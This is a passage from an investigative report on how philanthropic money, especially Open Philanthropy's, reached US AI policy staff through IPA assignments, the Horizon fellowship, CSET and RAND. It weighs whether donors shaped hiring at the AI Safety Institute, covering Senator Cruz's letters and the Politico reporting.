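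Christiano's opponents did not allege a donor's involvement either, although some of them had good reason to look for it. VentureBeat's report, whose sources were hostile to both the appointment and effective altruism, attributed the choice to Raimondo. In a letter to her of 1 July 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz complained that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows in several departments, including hers. That passage doesn't mention Christiano, who appears in a footnote to a different complaint, that officials carrying out the executive order had close ties to dominant AI companies. The footnote cites only his time at OpenAI. This is modest evidence, because Cruz's staff may not have known about the grants to ARC, but a critic with proof that Moskovitz's foundation had placed Christiano would surely have used it.

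The network could also have influenced the appointment without the foundation doing anything. If officials at the Department of Commerce had asked ten experts who should run the institute's tests, several would probably have worked for grantees, and many would have named Christiano. Anthropic's first five trustees illustrate how small the circle was. They included Christiano, the head of RAND, a grantee, and the head of Effective Ventures US, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement. Anyone looking for people who understood AI risk was quite likely to end up choosing among people who already knew one another.

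Hiring documents could show whether anything more deliberate happened. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace the hiring of Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser. The records showed who paid Buchanan's salary and that Jason Matheny, who had founded the Georgetown think tank where Buchanan worked, hired him. But the Examiner cautioned that these ties did not mean donors were dictating anyone's opinions.

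Nobody seems to have published similar records for Christiano. The most useful would be the department's emails from early 2024 about who should get the post, the job description, and the names of any other candidates. The lack of evidence against the foundation would count for more if someone had searched these records and found nothing.

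## How can private money pay for people in federal jobs?

Federal law normally bars outsiders from paying federal employees for government work, but several exceptions let universities and nonprofits keep paying people they lend to agencies. Rob Reich, one of the institute's first seven leaders, worked there at no cost to the government because Stanford kept paying him. Adam Russell, another of the seven, was on loan from the University of Southern California, and neither side has said publicly who bore the cost. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for either man's time at the institute.

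### The ban on outside pay

The U.S. Code's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States* makes it a crime for someone in the executive branch to receive "any salary, or any contribution to or supplementation of salary" from a private source for government work. Paying it is also a crime, so a foundation that topped up the wages of an ordinary NIST employee would break the law, as would the employee.

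In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the ban does not cover payments made before the recipient becomes a federal employee. The case concerned payments that Boeing had made to five executives who were leaving for government jobs. A donor who pays for someone's training or their years at a think tank is therefore well outside the statute, even if everyone hopes the person will end up in government.

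The ban also does not cover everyone who already works in an agency. Congress exempted special government employees, who are mostly part-time advisers, because few outside experts would give up a salary to advise an agency for a few weeks. Guest researchers, whom NIST uses in large numbers, are not federal employees. The most important route in this dispute is the IPA assignment, a temporary posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. These assignments come in two forms.

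| Route | Federal employee? | Who can pay | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal job | Yes | The government only | None, or the term of the job |
| Special government employee | Yes, with lighter ethics rules | The agency, an outside employer, both or neither | 130 days in any 365 |
| Guest researcher | No | Usually a home institution or a grant | Set by agreement |
| IPA detail | For ethics rules, but not for most other purposes | The home employer, which the agency may repay | Two years, plus two more |
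| IPA appointment | Yes | The agency | Two years, plus two more |

A fellowship supplies candidates and often money, but an executive agency still needs a legal way to bring the fellow in, either through one of these arrangements or by hiring them on federal pay. Knowing that someone was a Horizon fellow, for example, doesn't establish who paid them at the agency.

### How an IPA assignment works

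Congress designed the programme so that federal, state and local governments could lend one another staff. But *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*, a 1989 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that since 1975 agencies had used it mainly to bring in people from universities. *IPA Guidebook 2021* (2022), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tries to improve the federal workforce, lists foundations as well as universities and nonprofits among the "talent sources" that the Partnership wants to help place more people.

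The person's employer has to be eligible, as universities and state, local and tribal governments are. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the person checks the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status. Once one agency has certified a nonprofit, the others can rely on that certification indefinitely. The Department of Agriculture's list alone has more than 1,000 certified organisations.

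A policy think tank should pass this test easily. A foundation that only makes grants would find it harder, so a donor who wanted to pay for someone's time in government would normally fund an eligible organisation, which would employ the person and lend them to a federal agency.

The person must also have spent at least 90 days in a "career position" with that employer. This stops a nonprofit from sending a new hire to an agency immediately, but the delay is only about three months. The regulation doesn't define "career position" for nonprofits, so it is somewhat unclear whether people on one-year fellowships qualify.

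The agency, the employer and the person agree the terms of an assignment in writing before it starts. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, does not have to approve the agreement. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* says that agency managers should initiate assignments, and that the benefit to the two organisations should come before the person's wishes. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. Time still counts as continuous if it includes a gap of 60 days or less.

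GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found that the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration (which manages federal buildings and purchasing) usually arranged assignments under the programme through existing professional relationships instead of advertising them. Without an open competition, a well-connected group can place its friends more easily, which gives some support to the selection claim, that donors influenced whom the government chose. But bringing in a former colleague is also a normal use of the programme, so a prior relationship between an official and an appointee is weak evidence of a donor's influence.

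### Who pays, and which rules apply

Under a detail, the more common form, the person stays on the home employer's payroll and the agency can repay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits more should normally bear the larger share. Under an appointment, the agency pays the person directly as a temporary federal employee and can't reimburse the employer for salary. All the assignments GAO examined were details.

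In the 53 agreements GAO read, federal agencies most often covered all or most of the person's salary, benefits and travel, and in 25 they reimbursed the employer in full. The Department of Energy wanted employers to contribute at least 15 per cent. They did so in seven of the nine Energy agreements, which saved the department about $33,000 per assignment. NASA asked for at least 10 per cent but dropped the policy in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had no money for their share.

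GAO chose the 53 agreements to show a variety of arrangements, so they can't give a reliable rate for the whole government. None came from the Department of Commerce. Still, they show that the outside employer named on a payslip is a poor guide to who ultimately paid.

People on IPA assignments are subject to many of the ethics laws, some of them criminal, that bind federal employees. They can't take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's, and some must file public financial disclosures. A professor on loan from Georgetown would have to stay out of a decision about a grant to Georgetown. But the rule would not normally keep the professor out of a decision on a policy that one of Georgetown's donors favoured, unless the professor or the university had a financial stake in it.

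OPM's list of these laws includes the ban on outside pay. The 1970 act specifically authorises the outside employer's payments under the detail agreement, but the ban still applies to other money for the same work, such as a separate cheque from a donor.

OPM also limits what people on loan can do as managers. Under its guidance since July 2022, they can lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but can't rate a federal employee's performance, discipline them or reward them. The change followed a recommendation from GAO, which had found that NASA let people on loan do everything a normal supervisor does.

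### Poor central records

The federal government has no complete list of IPA assignments. The Department of Energy counted 53 people it brought in through the programme between the 2016 fiscal year and June 2019, but OPM's database showed only one.

OPM's database was nearly empty because OPM required agencies to report appointments but not details, and the agencies were using details. Agencies had also stopped sending OPM their written agreements after a rule change in 1997. From this database, OPM concluded that agencies rarely used the programme and that it wasn't worth reviewing. OPM was right that use was low, since people on loan made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each agency GAO examined, but its own data were too incomplete to show this.

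GAO recommended that OPM collect complete data. OPM refused, arguing that the reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. As of May 2024, OPM had not adopted the recommendation.

GAO found that the agencies themselves generally kept accurate records, although the Department of Defense could not say whether some of its components had any assignments. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had found a similar problem at that agency. So without a central list, no one can count donor-funded staff across the government, but the Department of Commerce should still have been able to list its own.

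### Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the White House

Ben Buchanan's case shows how easily people can mistake a reimbursed loan for a donor's subsidy. Buchanan was a professor at Georgetown and directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which at the time got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, and while there he used the 1970 act to hire Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan never worked at the institute, but Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, called him one of the chief architects of the executive order that the institute was set up to help carry out.

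Georgetown was eligible as a university, so CSET did not need separate certification. According to the documents the Washington Examiner obtained, the university kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

If Buchanan's salary and benefits came to $20,000 a month (an invented figure), Georgetown would pay that amount in March and the government would reimburse it in full at the end of the month. Taxpayers would have covered the whole cost of his work, with no contribution from Open Philanthropy. If CSET had set aside grant money for his salary, it could now spend that money on someone else. That would benefit CSET, but it would not be a payment to a White House official.

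If the government reimbursed only 85 per cent, Georgetown would pay the remaining $3,000 a month, and with no reimbursement it would pay the full $20,000. A donor would be paying for his government work only if its grant covered Georgetown's share. To show that a donor had paid, a reader would therefore need both the assignment agreement, which sets out how the parties share the cost, and the terms of the grant.

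On this evidence, the claim that donors paid Buchanan while he worked in government fails. There is good support for the claim that they paid for an earlier stage of his career, because Open Philanthropy gave money to the centre where he worked.

The selection claim is harder to judge. Matheny, a former head of a grantee, hired Buchanan, one of its senior staff, so the network clearly mattered. But the documents do not show that anyone at Open Philanthropy asked for Buchanan, and Matheny had seen his work firsthand, which is a good reason to hire him. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

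### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a much closer example of a donor paying federal staff. In March 2022 Politico reported that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Politico also reported that a Schmidt Futures executive had served in the office as an unpaid consultant while still on the philanthropy's payroll. Axios later wrote that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the IPA programme.

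Schmidt and Open Philanthropy both funded organisations that employed experts, some of whom went to work at the White House. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay, whereas the reports about Schmidt describe philanthropic money covering people's pay while they did government work. The law allows donors to fund such pay through an eligible employer if the parties follow the other rules.

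Schmidt's case shows that a rich donor has used this route. It is not evidence about the institute, which is in a different department and did not exist at the time.

### Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Gina Raimondo about her department's use of IPA assignments. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*.

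The executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House said in April 2024 that they had finished all those due within 180 days. Cruz pointed out that they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He asked who had done the work, and suggested that it might have been staff on loan whose salaries outside groups were paying. He wrote that the programme let agencies get "talent at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency", and cited Schmidt as a precedent. He also claimed, based on a New York Post article of March 2024, that Dustin Moskovitz was paying AI fellows through the programme at Commerce, the National Security Council and the Department of Defense.

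Cruz made too much of the gap between 150 hires and 100 tasks, which is hardly evidence of a hidden workforce. As he acknowledged in the same letter, agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees extra duties. NIST alone had thousands of employees, some of whom had worked on AI for years.

OPM's guidance clearly allows agencies to get staff for nothing, as Cruz said. But he wrote as if the programme normally worked this way, while GAO had found that agencies usually reimbursed most of the cost, in the same report he cited for its findings on records. He could not tell from an IPA assignment alone whether the government had paid for it.

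Cruz went further in his conclusion, writing that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, but his letter gives no example of a company paying a federal official. Its two examples of outside pay are Schmidt, who had left Google, and Moskovitz, who had left Facebook and was giving through a foundation. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic would have been a better argument, but Cruz didn't mention it.

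Cruz asked for a list of everyone working at the department under the IPA programme, as a special government employee, under a visiting scientists' scheme or through any similar arrangement. For each person, he wanted their title, office, work and route into the department, with a copy of any written agreement. He also asked how many people the department had hired for AI work since October 2023, how many existing employees had taken on AI tasks alongside their other duties, and how many had moved to AI full time. He wanted the office and duties of each of these people too.

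The Senate Commerce Committee had reason to ask because the Commerce Department was requesting money for more AI staff without disclosing how many it already had. The request covered 33 new full-time positions at NIST for AI research, standards and testing, plus six elsewhere.

The agreements would have been the most valuable part of any reply, because OPM tells agencies to record the cost-sharing arrangement in each one. Cruz's staff could have seen which employers had paid for people at the institute. They would still have needed to ask those employers where the money came from, because an agreement with a nonprofit doesn't have to list the nonprofit's donors.

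Cruz gave the department until 15 July 2024 to answer his letter. He said his staff had already contacted it about the subject and received no response. No answer to the letter seems to have become public, although the department may have replied privately. Axios suggested at the time that a Republican victory in the Senate could lead to a long investigation. Republicans won, and in January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman and a Republican administration took control of the department's files. But the committee doesn't appear to have published any staff lists or findings. Cruz's office did not respond when the Examiner asked for comment in 2026.

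This is weak evidence. Cruz may have found nothing interesting in the lists, never received them, or lost interest after President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office.

### Who was on loan to the institute?

Cruz's phrase about talent at no cost fits at least one person at the institute. Stanford lent Reich to it full time from April 2024 to January 2025. In a talk in March 2025, Reich joked that one of his main qualifications for the job was that he "didn't cost the government anything". He said the institute had been built on "couch change" from the department's budget. That understates Congress's support a little, since it had agreed to some funding, but the tight budget explains why a professor the government didn't have to pay was attractive. Reich also said that, as a political scientist, he found it strange that the law let outside bodies pay for government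 staff.

Stanford credits Rob Reich's leave "in part" to a programme for faculty who want to work in government or at a nonprofit (Stanford Impact Labs, *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*, 2024). The programme pays salary and benefits for up to two quarters of leave, and applicants are expected to have found a host organisation already (Stanford Impact Labs, *Scholars in Service*). Reich planned to stay for nine months (Stanford Impact Labs, *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments*), which is longer than two quarters. He has said he was using his sabbatical, so his sabbatical pay presumably covered the rest.

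Reich did not name the 1970 act, but an IPA detail without reimbursement is by far the most likely arrangement. He worked full time for about nine months, well over the 130 days that a special government employee can serve, and a guest researcher would not normally sit on an agency's leadership team.

Stanford paid Reich, one of the institute's first leaders, for his work there while he was on leave from the university. Stanford has many donors, including Open Philanthropy, but nothing connects the foundation's grants with Reich's leave. Establishing a connection would require finding out who funds the leave programme, and Stanford's descriptions of it do not include that information.

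Russell was on an IPA assignment while he was the AI Safety Institute's chief vision officer, according to *Adam Russell*, a biography from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He had already served on one from the University of Maryland, when he helped to launch a federal agency for health research, and he is now on another at the National Science Foundation. The biography doesn't mention who paid. If the Department of Commerce followed the usual practice of the agencies GAO examined, it reimbursed USC for most or all of his salary, but Reich's case shows that the AI Safety Institute was also willing to take people for free.

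The temporary assignment that MeriTalk reported for Conrad Stosz, the head of policy, was from one part of the federal government to another, so it did not involve the 1970 act or outside pay.

Nobody has published a list of assignments for the rest of the staff, so there may have been other assignments. A Freedom of Information Act request to NIST for Russell's agreement should show who paid him, if the agreement still exists. The regulation requires an agency to keep a copy of each agreement but lets the agency decide how long to keep it.

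## How large was the donor-funded training effort, and how much of it reached the institute?

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave at least $123 million for scholarships, a think tank and fellowships that help people move into technology policy, mostly in the United States. More than four-fifths of it went to the think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The part of the effort that places people directly in federal offices is the Horizon fellowship. The main published accounts of the fellowship don't list any fellows at the institute, but they leave out where most of the fellows went, so some could have worked there.

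### From scholarship to federal payroll

Suppose a biology student wins a scholarship to study biosecurity. A career adviser helps her find a junior post at a think tank, where she spends two years writing about AI and pathogens. A fellowship then pays for a year in a federal department, which hires her afterward. Donors could have paid for every step except the final job. Few people take all these steps, and many fellows come straight from a university or a technology company.

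The table gives the grants that are easiest to trace to each stage.

| Stage | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships and early training | Biosecurity scholarships; Centre for the Governance of AI | $5.0 million |
| Career advice | Successif | $1.1 million |
| Think-tank posts | CSET | $101.9 million |
| Fellowships | The fellows of 2022; a fellowship at Georgetown; Horizon | $15.0 million |
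| Permanent federal jobs | None, because the government pays | $0 |

For the first stage, Open Philanthropy lists $2,426,491 for biosecurity scholarships in 2022 and $2,537,600 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, to bring people into the field. It also recommended $1,149,000 over two years for Successif, which advises experienced professionals who want to work on risks from AI. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces an older record showing that the foundation was paying for study aimed at AI policy careers by 2020.

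The $123 million total is much too high as a measure of training because it includes CSET, a research centre whose staff mostly write reports. Without CSET, the total is about $21 million. The $123 million also leaves out many small grants to individuals, so it understates what the foundation spent on careers overall.

CSET received its money in three grants. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University* records $55 million over five years to launch the centre in 2019. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures lists a further $38.92 million over three years from August 2021. The total is $101.92 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its funding had passed $100 million. Some accounts give $97 million. They may have added the first $55 million to the $42 million that a CSET notice gives for the last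 grant, and missed the $8 million grant. CSET expected the last grant to support it through 2025.

### Horizon's money

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit CSET's first staff in 2019, as he described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere for training, but there were very few programmes.

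The fellowship started in 2021 as a project inside Open Philanthropy, because Zwetsloot had no nonprofit and had never run one. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described its aim as helping to "grow the community of people" working where US policy overlapped with the foundation's longtermist work. Horizon took over the fellowship after the first class.

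Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the first $2.9 million to January 2022. The money paid for the first 15 fellows, through grants to them and to some of their hosts, and for running the programme. The total was about $191,000 per fellow. The Washington Examiner describes the money as seed funding for Horizon, which is slightly misleading.

Horizon's own income was much larger. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this in 2023, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $100,000 in 2022. Together they supplied about 40 per cent of the total.

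Moskovitz and Tuna's real share could be far higher. Another $17.7 million came through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, and the filings name only the charity. If Moskovitz and Tuna recommended all these grants, their share would be about 98 per cent, but the filings don't show whether they did. Zwetsloot has said, however, that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon "launch grants", and the only large grant listed for 2022 is $6.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so at least part of that quite possibly came from Open Philanthropy.

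The year listed for a grant can also be misleading. Cause IQ puts Horizon's total contributions for 2023 at $3.9 million, a third of what Good Ventures lists for Horizon that year. Horizon probably counted the full value of a multi-year grant when Good Ventures promised it, whereas Good Ventures counted the money when it paid.

According to Grantable, Horizon spent about $0.2 million in 2022, $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. In total, that is less than a third of what it had received, and it had some $20 million in assets. The $30 million therefore overstates the cost of placing fellows in government by a factor of three.

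Some of that spending went to other organisations that place fellows. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). A list of Horizon's own fellows would therefore miss some of the people its donors supported.

Grantable has no filings later than 2024, but the programme has kept growing. According to *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job notice on the recruitment site MisuJob, it had taken more than 80 fellows since 2022 by January 2026, with 35 more due that year. Horizon now pays fellows between $78,000 and a little over $190,000, according to a notice from Rutgers University, so a year's pay for 35 fellows would cost between $2.7 million and $6.7 million.

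Horizon also started a part-time Career Accelerator in April 2025, with grants of up to $100,000 per person. Mediabistro's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* lists 45 participants in the accelerator's second group and 15 approved grants, and Horizon wanted to award more than $1 million.

### Who chooses the fellows and their offices?

Horizon chooses the fellows, and the fellows and their hosts then choose each other. Applicants don't need policy experience. For the class due to start in 2023, Open Philanthropy asked in *Technology Policy Fellowship* for a CV, a short essay and answers about the applicant's motives. It was looking for people with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts of AI", biosecurity and related technologies. Horizon's tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows.

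Horizon told the Examiner that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. That may well be true, but a programme that advertises on the Effective Altruism Forum and asks for people who care about long-term effects will attract effective altruists anyway. Three of the first 15 fellows had worked at research groups devoted to existential or long-term risk, according to the biographies Open Philanthropy published. By contrast, one fellow had studied algorithmic fairness and worked on ethical AI at Salesforce, and another had been a lobbyist for psychologists.

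The training is part-time, mostly online, and lasts about ten weeks. Fellows learn how Congress and the agencies work, practise writing for policymakers and hear from people who have done the job. The training ends with a weekend in Washington.

Fellows then choose which offices to approach as possible hosts, and Horizon introduces them to people there, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. In the original programme, anyone who found no host would drop out, but all of the first 15 found one. According to Binghamton University's notice, nearly 100 per cent of fellows now find a host, and most get more than one offer.

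Once a fellow starts, Horizon pays the salary and benefits, normally for one or two years, and the host directs the work, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot didn't want to pay much more because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

An agency can turn down any Horizon fellow, and donors have no formal say in the match. Horizon's fundraising policy also rules out money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to produce a specific policy. Horizon still has influence before the match, because it decides who enters the pool and makes many of the introductions. An office that gets an expert for free may also search less thoroughly for a better one.

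### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on to lead on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

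Politico tied the fellows to a "powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. The network's critics feared this would distract Congress from regulating harms that AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a licensing system for advanced AI might protect the companies that were already ahead. One of Politico's main sources was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He mocked the idea that AI would take over the world ("Terminator, blah blah blah") and asked what evidence there was for it.

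Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He also argued that licensing rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most and so help smaller competitors, which were building less dangerous systems. Many experts disagreed with that argument, according to Politico.

Zwetsloot answered the charge of bias the following month, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start and that Horizon took no policy positions. His examples of fellows' work included auditing AI tools for equity and studying Russian biotechnology. One fellow had helped to run the government's free Covid test and mask programme, which has very little to do with existential risk.

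Politico's basic facts seem sound. Open Philanthropy's own list of the 2022 fellows includes one in Heinrich's office and another at a Senate Commerce subcommittee. But Lazzaro was wrong, at least for the 2022 fellows, to write that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence, because Open Philanthropy had published every fellow's name and host.

Levine's reply was a fair description of Horizon in late 2023, but less so of the fellowship's early years. The class of 2023 applied to a programme that carried Open Philanthropy's name. According to the application page, any extension of a fellowship depended on agreement between "Open Philanthropy, the fellow, and a host organization". Zwetsloot may have made all these decisions himself, as he suggests, but he did so within a project that belonged to the foundation.

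Politico's investigation was weakest where it inferred what the fellows did for their hosts from who paid them. A fellow in a senator's office might write an AI bill or might spend the year answering letters unrelated to AI. To show influence, Politico would have needed to find a policy change that the senator would not have made without the fellow.

### The companies' own fellows

Two months later, Politico found that AI companies were paying for congressional staff too. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six new AI fellows from AAAS, a scientific society that has sent researchers to Washington for 50 years. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM supplied about 35 per cent of the fellows' funding. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon.

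The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies. By October the fellows were working in the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of five senators. Two of those senators, Heinrich and Rounds, already had fellows paid for by Open Philanthropy.

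AAAS defended itself much as Horizon had, saying that the funders had no part in picking fellows or offices. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that most people would oppose Bank of America paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

Stretton has since made a similar complaint about Horizon, which he described to the Examiner as the AI industry putting its staff into Congress. His objection fits the AAAS fellows better, because five companies paid for fellows in offices that were drafting laws about those companies. Horizon accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site for charities that seek grants. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic weakens the contrast, because he is his foundation's largest donor and also stood to gain or lose from AI policy.

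Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, funded the launch of TechCongress, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant who only wanted to work on AI was "a red flag". Horizon, by contrast, deliberately recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology.

All these programmes were filling a gap created by Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has paid for few technical staff since. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said philanthropy was "having to step in", but warned that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they learned with them.

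Horizon's effort is also fairly small by Washington standards. AAAS placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and the agencies in 2023 alone, over three times as many as Horizon placed in its first four years. Most of the people AAAS placed don't work on AI, so Horizon's share of AI policy staff must be larger than this comparison suggests.

Eric Schmidt reportedly went further than Horizon or AAAS. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* cites a Reuters report that he recommended people for high-level Pentagon jobs during the Biden transition. No similar recommendation from Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy for a job at the institute has become public.

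### Where the fellows went next

Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, two to Congress and three to federal agencies. The agencies were the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Only one of the three agency fellows, Lisa Einstein at CISA, was an AI fellow. The other two worked on biosecurity.

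By November 2025 the Washington Examiner had counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also listed placements at the Departments of Defense and Commerce, the White House, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but didn't say how many went to each. These placements make it unlikely that Horizon is a Democratic project. Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a member of Horizon's board. The fellows could still favour a particular view of AI, since people in both parties worry about it.

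Most fellows seem to stay in policy. According to Binghamton's July 2026 notice, more than 90 per cent of former fellows work full-time in policy or government. The share on the federal payroll is probably much lower, because that figure includes think tanks and Horizon has an obvious interest in a high figure. Two fellows described in the Examiner, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Department of Commerce, both received offers to stay in government. Einstein became CISA's first chief AI officer in 2024.

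It is less clear how many would have ended up in government anyway. For *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, all of whom thought Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service. But this is a small sample, and people tend to speak well of a programme that has just paid them for a year. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. A comparison with applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected would be much better evidence.

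### How many reached NIST?

None of the 15 fellows from 2022 went to NIST or any other part of the Commerce Department, but the institute didn't exist yet, so this is little evidence about later placements. The Examiner and Founders Pledge both list Commerce among Horizon's later hosts. The only placement there that either describes is a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, who studied how export controls might reduce risks from AI and biology combined. There are therefore no documented Horizon fellows at NIST, including the institute.

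A very rough calculation suggests that few Horizon fellows worked at the institute. If Horizon reached its target for 2026, it has placed about 115 people. If a fifth of them went to federal agencies, as in the first class, about 23 did so. Horizon or others have identified six main destinations in the executive branch: Defense, State, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and the White House. An even split would give Commerce about four fellows, at least one of whom was not at NIST. On these assumptions, the institute might have had zero to three. It could have had more, because an office that tests frontier models would appeal to AI fellows more than most other offices.

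Even one or two people placed by Horizon would matter in an office this small, especially if Horizon was still paying them while they worked there. Horizon could establish the number by publishing a list of its placements at NIST and their dates.

The TechCongress fellowship in AI safety is another possible route, though its advertisement named no funder. Horizon's $240,000 grant could have paid for part of the fellowship, but Impala's listing doesn't link the grant to any particular programme.

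These placements also lend some support to the New York Post's March 2024 claim, repeated by Senator Ted Cruz, that Moskovitz was paying AI staff at the Department of Commerce. Horizon, which pays its fellows, placed at least one in the department, and Moskovitz's foundation was Horizon's largest identified funder.

The dates are less certain, because Lazzaro's summary of the Politico investigation doesn't mention Commerce and the Examiner doesn't date the data scientist's fellowship. Someone from the class of 2023 could easily have been at the department by March 2024, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The claim that "Moskovitz was paying" also leaves out Horizon's other donors. If his foundation supplied 40 per cent of Horizon's money, $42,000 of a $105,000 salary came from him, and more if he also funded the anonymous accounts.

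The claim is not evidence that he was paying people at the institute, because the only fellow whose placement is public worked in a different bureau. That bureau writes binding export rules, so the fellow was closer to the government's real power over AI than anyone at the institute.

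## Did funded organisations shape what the institute works on?

At least one funded organisation had some influence. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that receives money from Open Philanthropy, helped the White House write the section of the 2023 executive order that gave the institute its first tasks. But the institute would probably have worked on much the same subjects without RAND. National security officials, allied governments and the Trump administration have all wanted it to test models for dangerous abilities, and Open Philanthropy's more unusual policy ideas never became part of the institute's work.

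### RAND's money and the executive order

RAND is a nonprofit that has done research for the US government since the 1940s. Its president, Jason Matheny, had earlier founded CSET. Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least two gifts in 2023 and let Matheny decide how to spend them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the larger, $10.5 million gift to October. The other, in April, was probably about $5 million, since press reports put the year's total at $15.5 million. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny spread the October gift over several projects, including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

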